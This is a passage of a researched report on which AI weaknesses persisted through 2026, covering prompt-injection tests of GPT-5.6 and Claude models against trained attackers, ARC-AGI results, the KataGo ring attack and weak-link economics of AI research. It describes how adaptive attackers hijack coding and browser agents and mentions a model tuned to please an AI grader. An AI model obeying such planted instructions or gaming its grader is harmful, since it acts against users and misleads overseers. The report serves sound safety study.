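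GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest attacks. The researchers had excluded the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and some whole categories of task, from its training. The model resisted roughly 50% to 89% of these held-out attacks, though grading errors made a perfect score impossible. The lowest failure rate OpenAI published, 0.05%, is for attacks typed directly into the conversation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

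OpenAI's results are hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's newer benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than GPT-5.5. They may both be right, because the tests differ. The human attacks that OpenAI replayed all arrived through the text of tool results, while the newer benchmark also includes agents that work from images of a screen. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training with images. Gray Swan also chose the benchmark's attacks because they worked on several models, and people may have written some that look nothing like GPT-Red's. If so, GPT-5.6 learned to resist the kinds of attack it trained on and became only a little better at resisting others.

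### What attackers can do when they adapt

Researchers had already learned not to trust low attack success rates from fixed tests. According to Dziemian and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) showed that adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence, easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results from testing its models against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and it made 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The last column gives results with probes, which are detectors that check outside content for planted instructions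 before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the scenarios changed. A success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, and the earlier figure mostly reflected the earlier attacker's limits. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

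Anthropic rightly describes these conditions as highly permissive. Shade had practised on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker seldom knows how the target's system is set up, and hundreds of attempts might attract attention. The figures are best read as what a determined attacker with inside knowledge could achieve, and are weak evidence of how often users are actually hijacked.

In the test of Fable 5.1 with the stronger attacker, every successful attack was on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A classifier passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they look as if they might involve dangerous cybersecurity work, and it did so for about 64% of requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. The cybersecurity safeguard therefore made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection. The result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because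 Gray Swan may have trained the stronger attacker against older Claude models, as it did the earlier Shade. If so, the test shows only that those attacks didn't carry over to Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's best results come from browser agents. None of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on, which combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. But the attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to these safeguards. What happened to Opus 5 in the coding test is a reason for some caution about a zero success rate from such attacks.

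### Capability or training?

The clearest evidence that training causes resistance comes from an experiment by Wallace and colleagues. They trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against different attackers, then tested them on attacks they hadn't seen. The copies trained against an attacker that was also learning became the most resistant, ahead of those trained against a fixed one. All the copies started with the same general ability, so capability can't explain the difference. OpenAI also reports that training against GPT-Red didn't affect GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities.

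Capability probably helps somewhat. In Gray Swan's first 2026 benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 20.0% against Sol. Reasoning before acting can also help. When Opus 5 operated a computer in Anthropic's September tests, attacks succeeded 0.18% of the time if it reasoned first and 3.57% if it didn't. This gap didn't appear in Anthropic's July figures because a configuration error left reasoning on in tests meant to run without it. But in the coding test with the stronger attacker, reasoning made Opus 5 slightly easier to hijack, and Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5 in the browser despite being more capable.

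Training against attacks does not always work well either. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, did worse in the Arena than the Claude and GPT models. The results seem to depend on how varied and strong the training attacks are, which is why OpenAI spent so much on GPT-Red.

More capable models are also better attackers. Without special training or practice, GPT-5.5 wrote attacks on the Arena's scenarios about as well as the human competitors, and GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI hopes to build a stronger attacker from each new model and use it to make the next model harder to attack. But criminals will have access to capable models too, and a developer must defend every task its agents perform because an attacker needs only one that is still weak.

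## Which other weaknesses have lasted, and what decides whether they do?

Many weaknesses that looked basic in 2025, including trouble with unfamiliar puzzles and long programming tasks, had largely gone by late 2026. Most of those that lasted occur where an opponent can keep searching for new ways to make the system fail, as with prompt injection, or where nobody can easily check whether the system did well. Miscounting objects in pictures fits neither case, so these two conditions can't be the whole explanation.

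### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet and the ARC Prize foundation design tests that people can pass without special knowledge but AI systems can't, at least at first. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, says that at least two people solved each one.

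Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Some of the progress on these puzzles came from work aimed directly at them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the stronger entries, which used an openly available language model. Several copies of the model each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and a further step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder also compressed the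 model, made it run faster and trained one version further with reinforcement learning. He credits the score of 87.22 to the combination of these methods rather than to any one of them.

General progress must have helped too, since the leading commercial models are general-purpose. But their developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the models had trained on similar puzzles.

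### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the player in a small turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need, so a model can finish a game and still score badly. That spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

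GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributed much of the low score to the test's setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

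The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply, which was that a single standard setup makes the comparison between developers fair. The foundation has since begun publishing results for both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model OpenAI released in September:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
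| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and no reasoning than it did on the standard setup with maximum reasoning effort, so forgetting had become the main obstacle. On the standard setup, it did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the setup keeps.

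With the memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had expected models to still need much more exploration than people, even after learning to finish the games. Astra wrote down each game's rules, positions and planned moves in a compact notation of its own.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the memory features, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Frieder's system, which he didn't train on the test games, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard by saving confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. So a model's poor memory between turns is a real weakness, but developers can largely make up for it with ordinary software.

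### Passing and lasting failures

Models have probably also become less sensitive to irrelevant details in school mathematics, like the small kiwis in Apple's experiment, though the evidence is indirect. They answered nearly all the easy mathematics questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam correctly, but the exam didn't repeat Apple's experiment. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics, so a model may have learned to ignore an irrelevant remark in a word problem and still be misled by one in a legal file.

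A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model has a lasting weakness. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for groups of related failures. It uses a language model to write new questions based on existing benchmark questions, with web search and code to help establish the right answers. Some new questions cover subjects the program hasn't tested yet, and others slightly vary an earlier question. The program tests more heavily where failures are common, then groups the failures by what the question was about and how the answer went wrong.

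The researchers used this program to compare successive generations of GPT and Mistral models. The older models' failures were spread widely, while the newer models' formed fewer, tighter groups. Some groups persisted from one version to the next, though the questions in them changed. Others stood alone, such as a group about hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics.

A group that persists may not have a single cause, because two models can fail on similar questions for different reasons. The models Huang and colleagues tested were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, their work suggests that many ordinary failures can be repaired with little training data once they are found. They trained two models on failures the program had discovered, and both improved on error-prone questions without getting worse on general tests. The gains grew until about 150 to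 200 training examples, then tailed off.

### The Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, had a weakness that was much harder to repair. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it wasn't good at Go in general and human amateurs could beat it.

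In the most effective attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all the stones in it. A person can learn the attack, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program based on KataGo. The attacking program also beat other leading Go programs it had never trained against, though much less often.

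KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of these positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

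Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but the new attackers found other attacks, and most of the reliable ones were further variations on the ring. These results show that the weakness survived about a year and a half of attempts to fix it, though they are too old to show whether it survives today.

Image recognition has an older version of the same problem. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and got past six completely and a seventh in part.

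### Checking an earlier list of barriers

For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour. The report, written when people still outperformed AI on tasks that took more than a few hours, describes six limitations and the evidence that would show progress on each. Most of the experts expected larger language models to be enough to automate this work, so they may have been inclined to name barriers they thought AI would overcome.

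The weakness in **original insight** has shrunk the most, at least in mathematics. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved another old problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. Neither result shows that AI can choose which hypotheses are worth testing in a laboratory, which was part of what the experts meant.

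**Long tasks** have also become much less of a barrier. AISI cited research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of software task AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, was doubling about every seven months. That trend pointed to AI completing month-long tasks half the time by 2030. Progress has been faster. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) puts the length at 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, first released in April 2026. That 240-fold increase is nearly eight doublings in about three years, or roughly one every five months. If this pace continued, models would reach month-long tasks (about 170 working hours) in late 2027. Even at the slower pace, they would reach them in 2028.

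**Reliability** is harder to judge. Few employers would accept work that is right half the time, so Mineault and colleagues also looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Suppose a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t would then be

S(t) = 2^(−t/t₅₀)

where t₅₀ is the length it completes half the time. Its success rate would be 80% at 0.32 × t₅₀. For models since GPT-4 the actual ratio has stayed at about 0.2, so Mythos's 16 hours shrink to about 3 hours at 80% reliability.

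The ratio for people is about 0.04, which Mineault and colleagues interpret as a gap that AI hasn't closed. People who get through the early part of a task become much less likely to fail later, perhaps because they notice and correct their mistakes. But people can have a low ratio and still fail often. In the data Mineault and colleagues use, people completed about half of 90-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve fitted to recent models implies that Mythos would complete about 87% of the 90-minute tasks, and it completes half of the 16-hour ones. These figures may understate what people can do in their own jobs, but they don't show that AI is less reliable than people on long software tasks. The remaining weakness is that strong models occasionally get very easy questions wrong, as Kelly and colleagues found.

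**Learning on the job** has improved in one of the two ways AISI described. Models can now learn an unfamiliar game within a session and use what they learned, provided the system keeps their notes or reasoning. Some of AISI's experts thought AGI would also need continual learning, in which a model keeps improving after release. The ARC-AGI-3 results aren't evidence of continual learning, because what the models learned in a game didn't change the models themselves.

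**Messy environments** still cause trouble. AISI cited a vending machine business that Claude ran at a loss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Agents also face people who want to exploit them, as OpenAI's trained attacker exploited the vending agent in its office.

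**Tasks that are hard to verify** show the least evidence of progress. AISI suggested looking for wins in competitions that a computer can't grade, such as essay prizes. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended work. Two months later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, a failing he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was negative too. If he is right, a weakness can return when a developer changes how it trains its models.

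### Progress where answers can be checked

AISI attributes the uneven progress to how easily a computer can check the answers. When checking is easy, developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. This works less well for a business strategy that takes years to succeed or fail.

This fits most of the cases. AI systems improved very quickly at mathematics, programming and ARC puzzles, which all have answers that a computer can check. It also fits Mowshowitz's complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra seems good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. A model trained on an imperfect grader's scores learns to produce outputs that score well, even where the grader is wrong.

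But easy checking helps only if training includes the situations in which the system fails. Models went on miscounting the mugs in a picture, even though a computer can check the count once somebody has labelled the picture. Every game of Go has a definite winner, but KataGo still had a serious weakness after playing millions of games against itself. It would seldom have encountered the ring in those games, because neither side had learned to play for it.

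### Missing data about how people think

Mineault and colleagues think these weaknesses come from the training data. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, which rarely shows how people noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. The researchers use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental processes that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own thinking, adapting to new rules, learning throughout life and understanding other people.

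To illustrate the problem, the researchers asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build a web app with three chess positions, each winnable in one move. The models could write the code for a chessboard with movable pieces, but they often filled it with invalid positions. In separate sessions, the researchers told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, what was wrong. It kept repeating the same approach, although it could have checked the positions with chess software it had already loaded.

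The researchers propose training models on records of thinking itself, such as eye movements, brain activity and people's spoken accounts of how they solve a problem. They suggest starting with about 500 hours of data to test whether this works.

One of their main examples has since reversed. In August 2026 they wrote that people quickly work out what to do in ARC-AGI's unfamiliar situations, while models struggle even with a lot of computing power. A month later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, and nothing ARC Prize or OpenAI reported suggests that it needed brain recordings.

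Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks that developers had reported for three leading models and found that almost none tested the abilities on their list. ARC-AGI-2 was one of two clear exceptions, so developers were already measuring the ability it tests, and that ability improved very fast. This supports the researchers' broader claim that progress comes where developers have good tests, though it weakens the case for collecting a new kind of data.

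The theory doesn't explain weaknesses in vision well. It relies on a classification that lists visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, but perception was the largest source of errors in the picture tests described earlier. Pictures are also plentiful, and counting the mugs in one hardly depends on private thoughts.

### A limited training budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, start from the fact that training takes finite time and computing power. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step may improve some abilities more than others. If step t improves ability i by ΔCᵢ(t), that ability's share of what they call optimisation energy is approximately

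Eᵢ(t) = ΔCᵢ(t) / Σⱼ ΔCⱼ(t)

They measure jaggedness by the variance of the total gains. If two abilities gain 9 points and 1 point, the average gain is 5 and the jaggedness is (4² + 4²)/2 = 16. If both gain 5 points, the jaggedness is zero.

According to their main theorem, concentrating energy on a few abilities produces uneven gains. The theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly during training, that no step makes any of them worse, and that the gain from a given amount of energy stays within fixed limits. Under these assumptions, an ability's energy is just its share of the improvement, so the theorem is close to circular and explains less than it seems to. Its exact bound can also fail, because an ability that receives half as much energy as another can gain just as much if it receives that energy when training is twice as productive.

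Shu and Wei are more informative about why an ability might receive little energy. Suppose training mainly rewards predicting the next few words and gives only a small weight, ε, to long-range planning. Each step then improves planning by at most about

η(δ + εM)

where η is the size of the step, δ is the most that word prediction helps planning, and M is the most that the planning reward would help at full weight. If δ and ε are both small, planning improves slowly however good the model gets at predicting words. The remedy is to reward planning directly.

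Direct training helped with prompt injection and with the failures that Huang and colleagues found, without noticeably reducing general performance. Shu and Wei warn, however, that effort spent on one ability can leave less for others unless the abilities share underlying skills. For many ordinary weaknesses, knowing what to train on may be a bigger constraint than computing power.

### An opponent who keeps looking

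None of these explanations accounts for what happened to KataGo after its developers learned of the ring attack. The developers could check the result of every game, generate as many examples as they wanted and train KataGo on them directly. Other developers used roughly the same approach to overcome weaknesses in mathematics and puzzles.

The difference is that the test changed in response to the repair. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles stay the same whatever a model gets wrong, so a model that learns to solve 96% of them scores 96%, and the remaining 4% matter little. An attacker, however, concentrates on whatever the model still gets wrong. If KataGo handles all but a tiny fraction of possible rings, a new attacker can train until it finds one from that fraction and then play it in every game.

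Prompt injection success rates fell sharply on fixed collections of attacks, as happens with other weaknesses once developers train on them, but rose again when Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Training on known attacks is still useful if it makes new ones hard to find. In Go it hadn't made them hard enough to find by 2024, since academic researchers could still train a winning attacker against each defence.

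## Can one weakness hold back everything else a system does?

KataGo's vulnerability to the ring attack lost it games only when an opponent knew to play for it. Other weaknesses do more damage. If an AI system doing research wrote perfect code but couldn't tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, it would waste most of its good work.

One weak step holds back the rest of a system when the other steps depend on it and nothing can replace it. Economists have modelled this in factories and offices, and the same arithmetic applies to AI. One bad step can cancel most of the gains from the others, but a modest improvement to that step can restore many of them.

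### When every step has to work

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. At its core, output is the product of the quality of each step:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q runs from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for perfect work. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the result is 0.5. The weak step also reduces the gain from improving other steps. Raising another step from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the output if all the rest are perfect, but only 0.05 if one of them is at 0.5.

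Many jobs work roughly like this. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. But quality multiplies only within a job, and an AI system does many jobs. A model that miscounts mugs can still translate a contract, because translation involves no counting. Anyone claiming that a weakness limits everything a system does would have to show that nearly all its tasks include the weak step.

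### How much one slow step costs

Kremer's product doesn't let anyone vary how far strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula that does:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, αᵢ is that task's weight, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. It is near zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are no use alone, and high for butter and margarine. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is less than 1, which makes every task a "weak link". Output would then be finite even if every task but one were done in infinite amounts, because the remaining task would limit it.

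Suppose a job has ten steps that take an hour each, and AI makes nine of them 100 times faster. Those nine take 0.09 hours in total, so the whole job takes 1.09 hours instead of ten, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even if the nine steps took no time at all, the tenth would still take an hour, so the job could never go more than ten times faster.

This assumes that the job always needs all ten steps in the same proportions. Often people can do more of a cheap step and less of an expensive one. A scientist who can run simulations almost for free may spend less time deciding which ones to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the speed-up for someone who divides her time in the best possible way:

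U = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

In this formula, β is the share of her time that the improved steps used to take, and g is how many times faster they became. For the ten-step job, β is 0.9 and g is 100.

| σ | Speed-up of the whole job | Most it could ever be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | no limit |

The same weak step can therefore limit a system severely or only mildly, depending on how well other steps can substitute for it.

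Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the US economy. They rely on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which put an upper bound on σ. One review of these studies arrives at 0.3, and some recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Data on computing also support a low σ. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This would be expected if computing were one weak link among many, because extra computing adds less and less when other tasks don't keep up. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide "what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test".

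In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds up growth only gradually. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects to economists taking these bottlenecks far more seriously than AI researchers do. However, a value of σ estimated for a whole economy is only indirect evidence about a single AI system.

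### A person at the weak step

The weak-links model also supports the opposing view. Tasks can't easily replace one another, but either a machine or a person can do each task. If AI can't do the tenth step, the job never gets finished unless someone else does that step. When a person does it at the old speed, the whole job still goes 9.2 times faster, so the AI's weakness limits the speedup but doesn't prevent the work.

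Once a person is doing the tenth step, further progress on the other nine adds very little. A tool that let her do her step in half an hour would make the whole job about 17 times faster, a larger gain than perfecting the other nine could achieve.

Gans and Goldfarb adapt Kremer's model, in which the qualities of different tasks multiply, to automation. They assume that workers put the time they save into the tasks that machines can't do. This raises the quality of those tasks, which makes everything else more valuable. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

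Where the weak step comes also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence in which AI can take over unbroken runs of steps. A weak step at the end requires one handover to a person, while a weak step in the middle also requires a handover back to the AI, and each handover has a cost. Fixing a step in the middle can join two runs into one, so a small improvement in AI can produce a large jump in productivity. Leaving a step to an AI that does it worse than a person would may even make sense if the handovers cost more than the mistakes.

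### When small errors add up

A system can also be fairly good at every step and still fail at the whole job. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the probability that all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

If a checker catches nine out of ten errors, and the model redoes each step it flags until it passes, about one step in a thousand fails unnoticed and the job succeeds 90% of the time. Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on an even stricter checker. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nobody had checked them, the probability of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million.

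Checking helps much less when the checker has the same weakness. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may miscount them again when it reviews its answer.

Having a person do one step helps most when most of the errors happen at that step. If the first 99 steps of a job each succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds half the time, the whole job succeeds 45% of the time. A person who gets the last step right 99% of the time would raise that to 90%. In the first example, the person would make almost no difference because no step was much worse than the others.

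Human checking can also use up much of the time that AI saves. If a person spent six minutes checking each of the nine fast steps in the ten-hour job, the job would take about two hours, which is five times faster than before instead of 9.2 times.

### Missing memory: a workaround or a repair?

People make up for their weaknesses with notebooks, calculators and colleagues, and AI systems can do much the same. A program that stores notes can help a model that forgets, and a search engine can help one that gets facts wrong. If the whole system does the job, it may not seem to matter which part supplies which ability.

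*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that one weakness can hold back a whole system. It compares intelligence to an engine whose power is limited by its worst parts, however good the rest are. It calls workarounds for these weaknesses "capability contortions" and argues that they hide the underlying problem and create "a brittle illusion of general capability". It considers long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, the most important weakness. A model that can't keep learning has "amnesia" and must learn the context again in every interaction, so it can't get better at a job the way a new employee does by learning its routines.

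Developers mostly work around this weakness by giving the model a lot of text each time, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks. For example, if a project adds ten pages of notes a day and the model rereads them all every morning, by the hundredth morning it will have read 49,500 pages to keep up with 990 pages of notes. Summaries would reduce the reading, but they leave things out, and it may be unclear in advance which details the model will need. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it gains experience.

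They make a similar objection to web search. Searching helps a model that can't reliably recall what it learned in training, but it doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experience. It can also replace one weakness with another by exposing the model to prompt injection.

Events in 2026 partly supported the case for workarounds. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, memory features in the surrounding software were enough to bring GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score. The improvement seems real, since the system did learn new games and play them efficiently.

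But a game is short, and Hendrycks and colleagues were mainly worried about work that lasts for weeks. Even the 16-hour tasks that Claude Mythos completes half the time amount to only two working days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months, but Levent Alpöge could carry the project from one session to the next.

Continual learning had made less visible progress. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an essay from early in the year, reported that some insiders had hinted at a coming breakthrough. But the best-documented gains that followed came from software that stores what a model has written. Stored notes may be nearly as good as memory for facts, such as the rules of a game. They are probably a worse substitute for skill, just as reading a surgeon's notes doesn't enable someone to operate. Missing memory had therefore become much less of a bottleneck for tasks that take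 hours, but its effect on tasks that take months remained largely untested.

Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues ask about the model's abilities, whereas an employer cares about what the whole system can do. These can differ because, as Morris and colleagues note, tools can substantially change the performance of both people and AI.

### Which weaknesses slow AI research?

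If a weakness slowed AI research, it would also delay the repair of every other weakness. To build a better model, researchers have to think of ideas, write code, run experiments on expensive computers and decide what to try next.

Prompt injection has little effect on most of this work. Agents inside an AI company can do much of it with the company's own code and data, which outsiders can't edit. The risk returns if the agents read outside websites or software, but the company can limit what they do afterwards. However, Jones warns that weak links can speed up harm even while slowing AI's benefits, because an attacker may need to break only one of them.

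Poor judgement about open-ended questions could matter much more. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from its models was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", as Kwa notes. If AI writes code almost instantly but people still choose every experiment, then choosing experiments is the slow step that limits the pace of research.

Kwa estimated how much this limits researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI sped up only the coding. If coding and other research had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers would have moved most of the saved time to the other work, and neither could have more than doubled. Because code output rose eightfold, Kwa inferred that the two can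 partly replace each other. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1, each researcher would be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

But much of the new code may be worth less than the old. Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, and that his colleagues produce a lot of "barely useful" code they would never have written by hand. If this is common at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is weak evidence about whether more code can make up for a shortage of good ideas. Kwa partly allows for this in his central estimate of 2.5.

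### How fast was AI research speeding up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

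In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to estimate how much of the speed-up was due to AI. They concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

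All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Several of their methods extrapolate recent trends, including the trend in "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, so they expect this weakness to shrink quickly. In the scenarios from their main model that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste had typically reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. This result is an inference from the pace of progress, so it can't replace a direct test of whether AI chooses experiments well.

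METR's evidence doesn't settle this either, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

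### Could a shortage of computing power slow it down?

The most convincing argument that bottlenecks will limit the acceleration of AI research is about computing power rather than any weakness in AI. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress on their own, because some of that progress comes from larger training runs. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast, because the gain in algorithms is only the square root of the gain in labour.

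Cotra raises this to about ten times for late 2026, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic employees informally reported about 12 times. On these estimates, a tenfold increase in what researchers can do has only doubled the pace of progress. The bottleneck already removes most of the benefit, but it hasn't prevented a large acceleration. Cotra expects the acceleration to compound as the models improve.

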